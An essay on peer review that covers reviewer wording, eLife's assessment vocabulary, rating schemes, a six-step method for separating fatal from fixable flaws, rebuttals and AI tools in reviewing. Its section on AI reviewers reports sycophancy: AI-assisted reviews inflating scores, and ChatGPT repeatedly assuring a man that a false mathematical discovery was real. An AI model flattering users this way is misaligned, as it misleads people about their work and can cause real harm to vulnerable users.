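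Forecasts of this kind could help a funder or a laboratory decide which ideas to try first. They are less useful for deciding whether an idea is a dead end, because they only compare two methods. Both may be useless, or the worse one may have a fault that somebody could fix in a week. Published papers and leaderboards also leave out most of the ideas that people tried and dropped. Wen and colleagues' system gives no reasons for its predictions, so a researcher whose idea it ranks lower does not learn what to fix. When the team trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell from 77% to about 48%.

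### What one reviewer can claim

A reviewer can state a flaw with confidence if the author can check it. The first reviewer of the lie detector was entitled to say that popular belief matched the truth on every statement in the collection, because anyone could check this by reading the statements. The same goes for an error in a proof or a counterexample that the author can work through. If one reviewer finds a real error that four others missed, it is still an error despite the low agreement among them.

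A general impression that an idea won't work deserves much less confidence. About half the variation in NeurIPS scores was personal to the reviewer, so a reviewer who scores a paper two points below average should expect another reviewer to score it only about one point below. Suppose a reviewer correctly predicts success or failure 60% of the time, like the best experts in Wen and colleagues' study. If a project had a 40% chance of success beforehand, this reviewer's prediction of failure, given without reasons, should lower that chance to about 31%. The lie detector in the earlier example was worth continuing with only a 25% chance of success, so this reviewer's doubts alone wouldn't justify stopping it.

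Authors' own judgments don't reliably correct reviewers' mistakes. Authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021 typically gave them a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26%. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. An author's confidence alone is therefore not a good reason for a reviewer to abandon a doubt.

If the verdict depends on an experiment nobody has run or a repair nobody has tried, the reviewer should usually give the probability of a definite outcome, such as a 30% chance that the detector will answer most of the new questions correctly after a month's work. A sensible starting point is how often similar projects have succeeded, adjusted for whatever is unusual about this one. The reviewer should separately say how valuable success would be, so that nobody mistakes excitement about the goal for confidence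 in the method.

A rough range is enough. If the reviewer's range for the lie detector is 2% to 10%, the project falls well short of the 25% it needs, and the reviewer can recommend stopping. If the range is 15% to 40%, the reviewer doesn't know whether the project is worth continuing, and would do better to say so and suggest the smallest test that could narrow the range.

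## How authors and readers interpret review wording and ratings

A reviewer can judge a flaw correctly and still mislead the author about how serious it is. Suppose the second reviewer of the lie detector had written only, "It might be helpful to include some questions that most people get wrong." The researcher could take this as an optional improvement and build the whole detector first, even though the reviewer may have meant that nothing else was worth doing until those questions had been tried.

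### Requests phrased as suggestions

Reviewers often ask for changes indirectly. In *The Discourse of Peer Review*, Paltridge (2017) examined 97 reports on papers submitted to *English for Specific Purposes*, an applied linguistics journal he was helping to edit. For each request for changes, he compared what the reviewer literally wrote with what the reviewer seemed to want. Some requests were plain instructions, such as "Reanalyze your data." Others were worded as statements of fact, such as "Research question 1 has not been dealt with in the paper," where the reviewer wants the author to deal with the question.

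Paltridge thinks reviewers meant many of their suggestions, and all of their recommendations, as instructions. He had to infer their intentions, so he may have misread some of them. But one reviewer's complaint that an author had not made "the major changes I have suggested" supports his interpretation.

Reviewers gave the fewest instructions to the authors who most needed them. Reports that recommended rejection contained 0.8 instructions per 500 words, compared with 8.5 in reports that recommended acceptance. Only nine reports recommended acceptance, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. An author who receives a rejection without instructions can't tell whether the reviewer thought the paper was beyond repair or just saw no point in listing repairs that would benefit another journal.

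Authors also have to guess how much a reviewer's question matters. A reviewer of one of Paltridge's book proposals asked whether it was "really necessary" to present a theory in such detail. Paltridge took this as an instruction and removed a whole chapter. A less experienced author might have thought the answer was yes and kept the chapter.

### The same phrase for opposite verdicts

Authors who want to know whether an idea is worth more work have the most trouble with phrases that could mean either that it is a dead end or that it is promising but incomplete. The first column below quotes reviewers from Paltridge's collection, and the other columns give meanings an author could reasonably take from each phrase.

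| What the reviewer wrote | Meaning if the flaw is fixable | Meaning if the flaw is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| "A good case study may be here." | The material is good but needs a better write-up | I looked for a case study and couldn't find one |
| "What do the findings mean?" | Explain the findings | The findings don't mean anything |
| "I am not sure if I have understood" | Write the argument more clearly | The argument makes no sense |
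| "I encourage the author to revise and resubmit" | I expect to like the next version | I don't want to be the one who says no |

One reviewer admitted doing what the last row describes. He told Paltridge that he finds it hard to write "reject" even when he knows a project is "fundamentally flawed". He lists as many problems as he can and then encourages the author to resubmit, although he doubts revision can solve some of them. Another reviewer said the most challenging part of the job was saying no gently.

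Authors also make the opposite mistake of reading a request for revisions as a rejection. In a later chapter on helping students to publish, Paltridge describes a friend whose first journal submission came back with a request for major revisions. She assumed that the editor wasn't interested and put the paper in a drawer. Her supervisor told her that the request was good news, so she revised the paper and the journal published it.

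An invitation to revise can therefore come from someone who wants the paper or someone who has given up on it. Paltridge advises new authors to treat anything short of a rejection as good news. This is sensible when the invitation comes from an editor, who has read all the reviews and has little reason to ask for a paper that the journal will never print. It is less safe when only one reviewer is encouraging. Research forums usually have no editor to check what a commenter meant.

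### Politeness, bluntness and praise

A reviewer's tone depends on who is writing as well as on how serious a flaw is, so authors may misjudge a flaw if they rely on tone. Paltridge found that reviewers who weren't native speakers of English typically made fewer indirect requests than native speakers. Native speakers also differed from each other. One asked for every change directly in all his reviews, while another always asked indirectly. If both had reviewed the same paper, the author might have thought that they disagreed about it.

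Reviewers can also soften their requests while sounding very sure of their opinions. Paltridge found far fewer hedges, such as "may" and "perhaps", in reviews than in published academic writing. He also found many phrases such as "I enjoyed" and "I regret". He thought this certainty discouraged authors from arguing back. An author may therefore be unsure what to change but convinced that the reviewer's mind is made up.

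Eve, Neylon and colleagues observe in *Reading Peer Review* that a blunt comment may hurt but leaves much less room for misunderstanding than one hedged to avoid offence. However, a comment can state its verdict bluntly without making the reason clear.

Hyland and Jiang (2020), in *This work is antithetical to the spirit of research*, collected 850 excerpts from reviews that authors had found harsh enough to post on a website for such reviews. About 30% of the comments gave an overall verdict, such as "This paper is so bad I cannot even reject it!" Another 24.5% attacked the authors' competence, as in "The authors are amateurs." The remaining 45% or so mainly concerned the research design, the argument, or the structure and language. One reviewer wrote that a paper's contents "violate the laws of physics", which would be a fatal flaw if true, but the excerpt doesn't identify the law or the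 part of the paper at fault.

Hyland and Jiang point out that these excerpts, which average only 19 words, aren't typical of reviews. The full reports may have given reasons not included in the excerpts. But an author who receives only such a comment can be quite sure that the reviewer disliked the paper but have no idea whether another experiment would help.

Counting the criticisms in a review doesn't help much either. Bakanic (1986), in *Tracing Social Science*, studied manuscripts submitted to the *American Sociological Review* between 1977 and 1982. Reviewers were as critical of the manuscripts the journal eventually published as of those it rejected, but they made more positive comments about the published ones. Paltridge's students are similarly surprised when he shows them how much criticism reviewers made of his own papers, most of which journals eventually published.

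Reviewers seem to mention faults in nearly everything, so the absence of praise may be a worse sign than a long list of faults. But praise doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The University of Manchester's *Trick or treat are you haunted by reviewer comments* (2016) notes that editors sometimes have to explain a rejection after very positive reviewer comments. Praise is more useful to an author if the reviewer says what deserves it. For example, "the method will probably work" is a reason to expect the project to succeed, while "the question is important" is not.

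### A fixed vocabulary

Authors might have less to interpret if reviewers chose from a short list of defined terms. eLife, a biology journal, has tried this on a large scale. Its editors and reviewers write a short assessment of each reviewed manuscript, using set terms for the significance of the findings and the strength of the evidence. The journal no longer accepts or rejects papers after review. According to Retraction Watch's *eLife won’t get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024), it publishes every manuscript that its editors send to reviewers, together with the reviews and the assessment.

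Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife’s assessment vocabulary*, tested whether readers understand these terms as the journal intends. They showed 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, one-line descriptions of imaginary studies. After reading that a study offered "solid" support, for example, a participant moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how strong the support was. The table gives shortened versions of eLife's definitions of the evidence terms and the participants' ratings.

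| Term | Definition, shortened | Median rating | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Exemplary work that sets new standards for a field | 95 | 90–98 |
| Compelling | More rigorous than the current state of the art | 80 | 70–86 |
| Convincing | Appropriate methods in line with the state of the art | 75 | 65–81 |
| Solid | Evidence broadly supports the claims, with minor weaknesses | 74 | 65–82 |
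| Incomplete | Evidence only partly supports the main claims | 20 | 10–30 |
| Inadequate | Evidence does not support the main claims | 10 | 5–20 |

Only 45 participants (15%) rated all six terms in the intended order. The same participants also rated a plainer scale, from "very weak support" to "very strong support", and 67% rated those terms in the intended order.

eLife's terms are less confusing for someone with a weak paper than the figure of 15% makes them sound. The plainer scale had only five terms, so participants had fewer chances to make a mistake. Another 44 participants ordered eLife's terms correctly except for swapping "convincing" and "solid", and most of the others were also only one or two swaps away from the correct order. Participants mostly confused degrees of good evidence. Few readers would mistake "incomplete" for "solid", since the medians are 54 points apart.

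Participants gave "incomplete" a median of 20, much closer to the plainer scale's "weak support" (15) than to its "moderate support" (50). That is low for a word that means "unfinished" in ordinary English and that eLife defines as partial support for the main claims. None of eLife's terms had a median between 20 and 74, so editors have no word that readers would place near the middle. Editors may write "incomplete" to mean that a paper is partly supported but unfinished, and readers may conclude that the evidence is poor.

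"Useful" is the lowest of eLife's five ratings for significance, but an author could easily take it as a compliment, since participants gave the word a median of 60. "Important" and "valuable" are supposed to be different grades, but participants rated them almost the same, at 72 and 70.

Participants saw each term without the paragraph that would normally surround it, which can matter a great deal. In one of eLife's sample assessments, the theoretical analysis is "incomplete and would benefit from more rigorous approaches". In another, the functional analyses are "inadequate" because they rely on a very limited set of drug treatments. In both cases, authors can see what to do next from the explanation but not from the term alone.

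Hardwicke and colleagues suggest printing the whole scale beside each assessment and highlighting the chosen term, perhaps with a range of numbers for each term. Earlier research on words such as "likely" found that most readers don't look up definitions printed elsewhere. Hardwicke and colleagues would also consider showing each reviewer's rating separately instead of making the reviewers agree. These changes would give readers a better idea of how strong the reviewers think the evidence is, but not of whether the reviewers expect the authors to be able to strengthen it.

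### What happened to the weak papers

eLife's records show how often authors did strengthen it. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, an analysis that the journal published in 2026, compares the first and final versions of 2,051 articles. Editors had rated the evidence "incomplete" in 475 of the first versions, and by the final version the rating had risen for 364 of these (76.6%). They had rated it "inadequate" in 41, and the rating had risen for 33 (80.5%).

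"Inadequate" was a worse sign than "incomplete", though 41 "inadequate" papers are too few to say by how much. Only 22 of the 41 (54%) reached "solid" or better, compared with 77% of the "incomplete" papers. Another 11 improved, but apparently only to "incomplete", and counting them as successes makes "inadequate" seem the better sign. Even so, the "inadequate" papers were far from hopeless.

Editors use both terms to describe how well the evidence now supports a paper's claims. An author can't learn from either term whether the missing evidence can be obtained. Suppose the researcher had submitted a paper on the lie detector before running the month's test. The editors could fairly have called the evidence "inadequate" because nothing in the data separated truth from popular belief. They could have used the same word if the argument about expert belief were sound and no data of this kind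 could ever separate the two, although the researcher would then have needed a different idea instead of a month's work.

The improvement rates also leave out authors who never finished. Adamson began with 2,918 articles and excluded 516 that had no final version by the end of 2025. Coincidentally, the analysis also includes 516 weak articles (475 plus 41). In the worst case, where all the excluded articles started out weak and never improved, the combined improvement rate would fall from 77% (397 of 516) to 38% (397 of 1,032).

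The true figure is almost certainly higher, and an earlier version of the analysis helps estimate by how much. That version, Adamson and Collings's *Investigating Changes in Common Vocabulary Terms in eLife Assessments Across Versions*, covered the same articles but stopped at the end of 2024, when 1,291 had a final version and a single evidence term. About 22% of those had started out weak. Subtracting the earlier figures from the later ones leaves about 760 articles that took longer, of which about 31% had started out weak. Since weak articles took longer to finish, they are probably overrepresented among those that haven't finished. But the slow ones that did finish improved as often as the fast ones, about 77% of the time.

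| Share of the 516 unfinished articles that started out weak | Combined improvement rate if none of them improved |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 31%, as among the slower finishers | 59% |
| 50% | 51% |
| All | 38% |

Between half and three-quarters seems a reasonable guess. Adamson also excluded 351 articles because the editors had used more than one term for the evidence. Some of their assessments probably resembled eLife's sample assessment about cell migration, which calls some of the imaging "compelling" but the functional analyses "inadequate". If so, the analysis omits some of the papers whose authors could see most clearly which part to fix.

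A rating can rise because the authors ran the missing experiment, or because they kept the same evidence and claimed less. If they gave up the core claim, the flaw wasn't fixable as far as the original idea is concerned. A rating that stayed low doesn't prove that the flaw was fatal, because authors can declare a version final at any time. Adamson mentions that some stop because they have run out of funding or moved to another laboratory.

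Editors had also already chosen these articles for review, so the rates don't measure how often a weak idea on a forum, or a weak manuscript that an editor turned away, could have recovered. The rates are still good evidence that authors shouldn't treat "incomplete" or even "inadequate" as the end of a project.

Ratings of significance changed less than ratings of evidence, rising for 20% of articles compared with 44%. Adamson's explanation is that new experiments can better support a claim, while a paper's importance depends largely on its original question. This fits the chemistry manuscripts discussed earlier, for which criticisms of relevance were a worse sign than criticisms of methods. An author choosing between two problems of similar size may do better to tackle the one about evidence.

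### When a description becomes a threshold

eLife wanted to replace the verdict of acceptance or rejection with a description, but other organisations still needed a verdict. In October 2024, Clarivate, the company that runs the Web of Science index of research papers, stopped indexing new eLife articles. Retraction Watch reports that it cited a policy about journals that separate publication from "validation by peer review". Many institutions and funders require their researchers to publish in indexed journals, and eLife saw an effect on submissions.

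eLife responded by sending Web of Science only final versions whose evidence it had rated "solid" or better. It estimated that 93% of its papers would stay in the index. In an update, eLife said it would still lose its impact factor, the citation score that many institutions use to rank journals, because partly indexed journals don't get one.

For an author whose institution relies on the index, a final rating of "incomplete" now has much the same effect as a rejection. The definition hasn't changed and doesn't imply that the work should stop, but by choosing the word, an editor now also decides whether the paper will count towards the author's promotion. This gives authors a stronger reason to improve their papers, but it may also tempt them to narrow their claims until the evidence looks solid. A funder or hiring committee that wants to know whether the research is worth continuing would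 do better to read the assessment than to check whether the paper is in the index.

### Rating soundness and interest separately

A reviewer who must give one overall score has to combine judgments of how sound a paper is and how exciting it is, which may differ. Suppose a reviewer rates two papers out of five. The first is careful but dull, so it gets 4 for soundness and 2 for excitement. The second has an exciting idea but a bad experiment, so it gets 2 for soundness and 4 for excitement. Both average 3. The first author should perhaps look for a better question, and the second should run a better experiment, but neither could learn this from the average.

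The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, has separated these judgments for some years. An ACL reform proposal distinguished whether a paper has enough substance to deserve publication from how it ranks against others competing for a place at a conference. The proposal included a separate outlet for papers outside the main conference proceedings, and the first volume appeared in 2020 as Findings. Reviewers for ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that the association's conferences share, now score soundness and excitement separately and also give an overall assessment.

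The expert in Si and colleagues' study praised an idea on the assumption that it would work. Separate scores would have let the expert record that excitement without seeming to vouch for the method. But a soundness score rates how well a finished paper supports its claims, not the idea's chance of success or what the researchers could still do.

Eve and colleagues describe two other approaches to review. Reviewers for the journal PLOS ONE are supposed to check only whether the research is technically sound, not whether it is novel or important. The publisher F1000 puts papers online first, then has reviewers choose one of three labels. "Approved with reservations" means the paper needs "key revisions" to become fully sound. "Not approved" means "fundamental flaws" seriously undermine its findings and conclusions.

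| Rating scheme | Support for the claims | Importance or interest | Whether the flaw can be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, revise or reject | Part of one verdict | Part of the same verdict | Implied by an invitation to revise |
| eLife | "Inadequate" to "exceptional" | "Useful" to "landmark" | No rating |
| ACL Rolling Review | Soundness score | Excitement score | No rating |
| F1000 | Three labels | No rating | Partly, in the definitions of the labels |

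F1000's definitions come closest to separating fixable flaws from fatal ones, but they apply to the paper rather than the idea behind it. The old request for revisions also implies that the flaw is fixable, but reviewers don't always mean it, as shown by the one who couldn't bring himself to write "reject".

Two separate scores wouldn't have revealed the disagreement about the lie detector either. Both reviewers thought a working detector would be valuable, and both noticed the same flaw in the data, so they could have given the same high score for excitement and the same low score for soundness. The researcher would have had to read their comments to learn that one thought the method had failed and the other thought it needed a few hundred more questions.

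## Writing a review that separates fatal from fixable flaws

A reviewer's comments often don't show which flaws are fatal. *Reasons Reviewers Reject and Accept Manuscripts* (Bordage, 2001) analysed the reviews of 151 papers submitted to a medical education conference. At least one reviewer recommended rejecting 123 of them, and these reviewers gave 1,053 reasons. Bordage couldn't tell which reasons were fatal flaws and which were minor complaints. The ratings were no clearer, because 38% of the reviewers who recommended rejection hadn't marked any part of the paper as unsatisfactory. Yet the conference accepted 55 of the 123 papers after revision.

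A reviewer can make the difference clear in six steps:

1. State the core claim in words the author would accept.
2. For each serious flaw, say what it defeats: the core claim, the evidence for it, or a later step.
3. Say whether a repair is known, conceivable or apparently impossible.
4. Give one level of confidence for the flaw and another for the repair.
5. Name the evidence that would change the verdict.
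6. List optional suggestions separately.

### Stating the claim and sorting the flaws

The first two steps resemble advice in *The hard part isn't noticing when papers are bad*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author often criticises new papers at length, but has often found after looking further that a paper with serious methodological problems was still right about its core claims. The author thinks critics should understand a paper well enough to summarise it in a way its authors would agree with, and should say which criticisms are fatal to the core claim.

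A commenter with experience of computer science conferences replied that most reviewers there already summarise the paper and put minor remarks in a separate section. But a summary can be accurate and still miss the core claim. "The proposal trains a detector on statements marked true or false" is an accurate summary of the lie detector proposal, but it doesn't show what the reviewer thinks the detector has to achieve. If the reviewer writes that down, the researcher can correct it. Several researchers had to correct Soares after he had already criticised plans they didn't hold.

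Conferences can help by having authors declare what kind of claim they are making. For 2026, NeurIPS let authors label a paper "Concept & Feasibility" if it presents a highly novel idea that is too large to validate in one paper. Reviewers can't change the label. They should still expect strong support for the idea, but not a complete test of it. Authors who choose the "Negative Results" label have to explain the result instead of just reporting that an experiment failed, but they don't have to offer a remedy.

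The second step is to sort flaws by what they defeat, which is safer than sorting them by type. The LessWrong author thought critics should rarely dwell on typos, formatting or missing citations. One commenter objected that some papers are so badly organised that readers can't tell what the author is trying to say, and that authors who overlook a whole body of earlier work may have overlooked good reasons to doubt their method. If a missing paper only had a similar idea first, the author can add a citation, but if it showed that detectors of this kind fail, the omission threatens the core claim.

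Deadlines can also affect what counts as fatal. Bordage thought that authors could fix overstated conclusions and wrong statistics, but that a poor study design was probably fatal. The conference gave authors a month or two to revise, which is long enough to redo an analysis but not to run a new study. A flaw that is fatal to this year's paper may be fixable by next year, so the reviewer should say whether the verdict is about the paper or the idea.

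Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer (2017) based *How to Write an Effective Referee Report* on their experience as journal editors and on letters from former editors of six leading economics and finance journals. They think many referees present minor blemishes as serious problems to look clever. An editor who isn't a specialist may not notice that the problems are minor. This hurts ambitious papers most, because they tend to have more unresolved problems than routine ones. Berk and his co-authors advise referees to ask whether the flaws invalidate the contribution.

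### Repairs and confidence

A reviewer who calls a flaw fatal should give the author an argument. Berk and colleagues describe a senior referee who recommended rejecting a theory paper because he or she did "not believe the proof". Other referees wrote that results failed "the smell test". Neither comment gives an argument, as a counterexample would. If the authors find a mistake in the counterexample, their claim stands, and the referee can't then appeal to general scepticism.

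Reviewers should be equally careful about repairs. A repair is "known" if the reviewer can describe it and has good reason to think it works, and "conceivable" if the reviewer can describe it but isn't sure it works. "Apparently impossible" should mean that the reviewer has an argument that rules out a whole class of repairs. A reviewer who searched only briefly and found no repair should say that instead.

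The *Instruction for Reviewers* for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning includes a similar check. Before giving a low score, reviewers should ask whether the authors could deal with the problems in a rebuttal (a written reply to the reviews) or whether the problems go deeper. Authors had one week and one page for their rebuttals, so the month of extra questions for the lie detector would count as a deeper problem by that test.

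Review scores often don't show whether a paper's flaws are fatal or fixable. The machine learning researcher Ahmad Beirami, whose reviewing advice Jaiswal has collected, would give a paper 3 or 4 if major revisions could save it, and 2 or 3 if it is fundamentally flawed. An author who receives a 3 can't tell from the score which he meant.

A single confidence score has a similar fault, because a reviewer can be almost certain about a flaw and very unsure about the repair. Berk and colleagues want referees to make a decisive recommendation but think it is fine to explain what makes it uncertain. A referee who lacks some expertise can suggest somebody who has it and say what that person should check. They object only when referees ask for a second opinion to avoid making a decision or studying the details.

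### What would change the verdict

ICML, another large machine learning conference, asks reviewers to include a question on the review form only if the answer would probably change their evaluation, clear up a confusion or address a critical limitation. Reviewers also have to explain how possible answers would change their evaluation, so authors can decide whether an experiment is worth running.

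Separating fatal from fixable flaws works only if reviewers keep their word. Berk and colleagues describe an invitation to revise as an implicit contract: the referee will recommend publication if the authors deal with the listed problems. One editor recalled a referee who asked for a list of changes and, after the authors made them, recommended rejection for "insufficient incremental contribution", an objection the referee could have raised in the first report.

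Referees should also consider how much work their requests create. Another editor handled a paper based on 19 years of data that the authors had collected by hand, partly from paper archives. The referee asked for a twentieth year, which was unlikely to affect the results. The editor told the authors to ignore the request and never used that referee again.

The final step, separating optional suggestions, is the easiest to adopt. Reviewers for TMLR, a machine learning journal, must say whether each change they request is critical to their recommendation or would simply strengthen the work. Berk and colleagues recommend separately numbered lists for essential changes and optional suggestions, and think that failing to distinguish the two is perhaps the most common and most serious mistake in requests for revision. Few authors can safely ignore an unlabelled suggestion, however trivial. A referee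 who has labelled a change optional can't later recommend rejecting the paper for omitting it.

### A vague review, rewritten twice

Suppose a reviewer of the lie detector writes this:

> This is an interesting direction and the proposal is clearly written. However, I am not fully convinced that the detector will generalise, since it may be picking up on something other than truth. The related work section could be expanded. Have you considered a larger model? Some harder questions might also help. The proposal is not quite ready, but I encourage you to continue.

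The researcher could reasonably respond by reading more papers and renting more computers. Only one of the criticisms matters much, and the reviewer hasn't said what the detector might be picking up. If the reviewer thinks the flaw is fixable, the six steps might produce this:

> As I understand it, your core claim is that a detector trained on questions people can check will usually work on questions they can't. Please tell me if that is wrong, because the rest of this review depends on it. I have two essential concerns. The first is that in every training statement, the popular answer is also the true one, so the detector may learn to track popular belief. I am almost certain about this flaw, because I read the statements. It undermines your evidence, but the core claim could still be true. You could repair this by collecting about 300 questions that most people get wrong but that experts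 and the model get right, then training on half and testing on the rest, which should take about a month. If the detector gets at least 80% of the test questions right, I will recommend the full project. I think the chance of that is about 40%. If it gets fewer than 60% right, I will recommend stopping, unless you can show that the test was faulty. In between, I would want a larger test. The second essential concern is that a detector that passes could still be tracking expert belief, which would defeat the core claim for questions that no expert can answer. A repair is conceivable, but I don't have one I trust. I wouldn't delay the first test over this, because it should take only about a month and may settle the matter. A concern for later is that running the detector on every answer might double the cost of operating the model, which matters only if the detector works. Discussing more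 of the earlier work and trying a second model are optional, and I won't hold it against you if you do neither.

Now suppose the researcher had proposed something more ambitious, and promised a guarantee instead of a detector that usually works. The same vague review would have fitted that proposal just as well, but the rewritten one has to reach a different verdict:

> As I understand it, your core claim is that training on enough questions with expert-checked answers guarantees an accurate detector for any model, even on questions that no expert can answer. Imagine a model that represents both what is true and what experts believe. The two agree on every question that the experts label correctly, so a detector that reads expert belief fits your training data at least as well as one that reads the truth. But it will miss any falsehood that experts would accept, which defeats the core claim.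 A repair seems impossible as long as experts supply all the labels, because they would also label any extra questions, however hard. Choosing the simplest detector doesn't restore the guarantee, because expert belief may be easier to read than truth in some models. I know of no other source of labels for questions that experts can't answer. I am about 95% confident in the counterexample and 85% confident that nobody knows a repair. I would change my mind if you found a contradiction in the model I described, or labels from another source that could separate the two detectors. I recommend that you stop working on the guarantee. I haven't shown that such detectors usually fail, so a proposal to measure how often they work would need a separate review.

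This review has no optional suggestions, because a longer related work section wouldn't fix the guarantee. Paltridge found that reviewers gave very few instructions when they recommended rejection. But this reviewer names two ways to overturn the verdict, so the researcher still has something to do, and also learns that the less ambitious project remains open.

### Tests of AI feedback and review forms

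In late 2024, ICLR tested whether AI feedback would help reviewers write better reviews for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a tool that sent reviewers suggestions about vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and authors never saw it.

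Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But those 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the tool's average effect. Across all the reviews selected for feedback, the average review grew by only 14 more words than in the control group. Authors' replies were 6% longer. The papers' acceptance rate didn't change significantly.

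Two of the revisions show what the tool could and couldn't clarify. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The tool suggested asking how the method might work for other visual tasks, and the reviewer added that question word for word. The authors then knew what to discuss, but not whether the omission could lead to rejection. Another reviewer had only called an assumption "strong". Prompted by the tool to explain why that was a problem, the reviewer described relaxing the assumption as possible future work, so the authors could guess that the objection wasn't fatal.

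Thakkar and colleagues didn't measure whether authors became better at telling fatal flaws from fixable ones. Somebody could test this by asking authors which comments they thought decided the recommendation and comparing their answers with the reviewer's. Reviewers may also resist help with deciding which flaws are fatal. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

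A more detailed form can prompt reviewers to write more, though some of what they add is repetition. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of medical research, replaced a 13-item review form with an open-ended one in 2018, after authors complained that the reviews were burdensome and repetitive. Ghazaryan, Broitman and Sox compared 61 reviews on the old form with 38 on the new one in *Differences in the Style and Quantity of Reviewer Comments*.

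| | 13-item form | Open-ended form |
|---|---|---|
| Average comments per review | 39.4 | 17.7 |
| Comments that repeated an earlier one | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Positive comments | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| Criticisms that led to a change in the report | About 40% | About 40% |

The last row is equivalent to roughly 16 changes per review with the detailed form and 7 with the open one. The extra changes may have been valuable, or just the kind of busywork that Berk and colleagues complain about. PCORI didn't assign the forms at random, and the sample was too small to link the differences to the quality of the reviews. The comparison also didn't measure how clear the verdicts were. Still, the comparison gives some reason to expect that extra boxes will produce extra comments, so a form designed around the six steps should probably have few boxes.

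### What author replies change

Authors can test a reviewer's verdict by replying to it. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after authors replied at two ICLR conferences.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that rose | 17% | 23% |
| Scores that stayed the same | 81% | 75% |
| Scores that fell | 1% | 1% |

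Similarly, *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that the overall score changed after the rebuttal in 29.7% of the reviews it examined, usually by half a point.

The changes at ICLR were mostly to borderline scores, and the most common was from 5 to 6 out of 10. Small changes can still affect which papers get in. ICLR accepts a little over 30% of its papers, and nearly 20% of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the replies had fallen out of that group afterwards. But more than 40% of the papers whose scores rose still weren't accepted.

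Scores were more likely to rise when authors answered with evidence than when they defended themselves vaguely. However, the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores were better predictors than anything the authors wrote. Reviewers who initially gave lower scores than their colleagues tended to raise them, perhaps because the authors persuaded them or perhaps only because they saw the other scores. The data are observational, so Kargaran and colleagues don't claim that good replies caused the increases.

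An unchanged score is also hard to interpret. For the 2025 conference, reviewers joined the discussion in 87% of cases where they raised their score but only 39% of cases where they didn't change it. A silent reviewer may have thought the flaw was fatal or may never have read the reply, and the authors can't tell which. NeurIPS therefore asks reviewers who haven't changed their minds to acknowledge that they have considered the response. CoRL requires every reviewer to say whether the rebuttal dealt with their concerns and to justify the final recommendation.

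CoRL also introduced a rule in 2026 that lets it reject a paper without a rebuttal if no reviewer or area chair (the person who oversees the paper's reviews) gives it at least a weak accept. CoRL reasons that rebuttals rarely rescue such papers, which fits the ICLR data. But the rule leaves authors no chance to correct a misunderstanding, so CoRL tells reviewers to write reviews that can stand on their own.

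### AI systems as reviewers

Researchers can get an AI system to review an idea within minutes, but a favourable answer may mean little. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR in 2024 raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. An AI system's approval therefore isn't directly comparable to a person's, although the extra praise may have been deserved, since human reviewers might have been too harsh.

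Chen and colleagues summarise earlier evaluations in which language models often gave generic praise and shallow or inaccurate feedback. GPT-4 was better at well-defined tasks such as finding errors and working through a checklist than at judging a whole paper. Current systems are far more capable, so these findings are little help in predicting which errors they would miss. A more capable system could still be sycophantic.

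An author who gets no criticism from a system instructed to be cautious has learned very little about whether the idea works. The ICLR tool rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. It also never tried to raise new objections.

The consequences can be worse for people who have nobody else to ask. In August 2025 the New York Times reported that ChatGPT had convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. Over three weeks he asked it more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to a different chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly false.

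Asking the same system for another verdict was therefore no substitute for checking. An author will usually learn more by starting a new conversation, leaving out who had the idea, and asking for the best counterexample and the simplest test that could refute the core claim. The author can check a counterexample regardless of who produced it. The forecasting system that beat experts at choosing between pairs of ideas gave no reasons, so an author can't check its predictions this way.

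Conferences disagree about how much reviewers should use AI. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 has a strict version that bans it and a permissive one that allows it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Even under the permissive version, reviewers can't ask a model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for its authors. CoRL lets reviewers use AI to explore ideas after they have read the paper and formed their own view, but requires them to disclose it. AAAI, a general AI conference, went further in 2026 by including AI-generated reviews alongside human ones. NeurIPS also planned an *AI reviewing experiment* for 2026 to record how reviewers work with a language model and compare how different conditions affect their reviews.

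CoRL's order seems sensible for judging whether an idea is a dead end. A reviewer who has already written down the core claim and the main flaw can use an AI system to look for a repair they missed. If the reviewer starts with the AI's summary, they may judge a claim the author never made.

### Blunt verdicts and newcomers

One objection to this procedure is that a newcomer who reads "this defeats the core claim" may give up on research, not just the idea. An experienced researcher has had other ideas rejected and knows that this is normal. The usual reply is that vague reviews hurt newcomers more, because they have less experience interpreting them. The researcher who received the vague review of the lie detector could spend a year on a larger model before finding out what the reviewer had already suspected.

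The trials described above didn't measure how many newcomers leave because of a blunt review or how much time others lose to a vague one. But much of what people dislike about blunt reviews has nothing to do with the verdict, so a reviewer can avoid it and still call a flaw fatal. Berk and colleagues tell referees not to insult authors or guess at their motives, and quote an editor who thought that nasty language undercuts a referee's criticisms. AAAI advises reviewers to write about "the work" rather than "the authors" and to phrase comments as they would when speaking respectfully to the authors in person.

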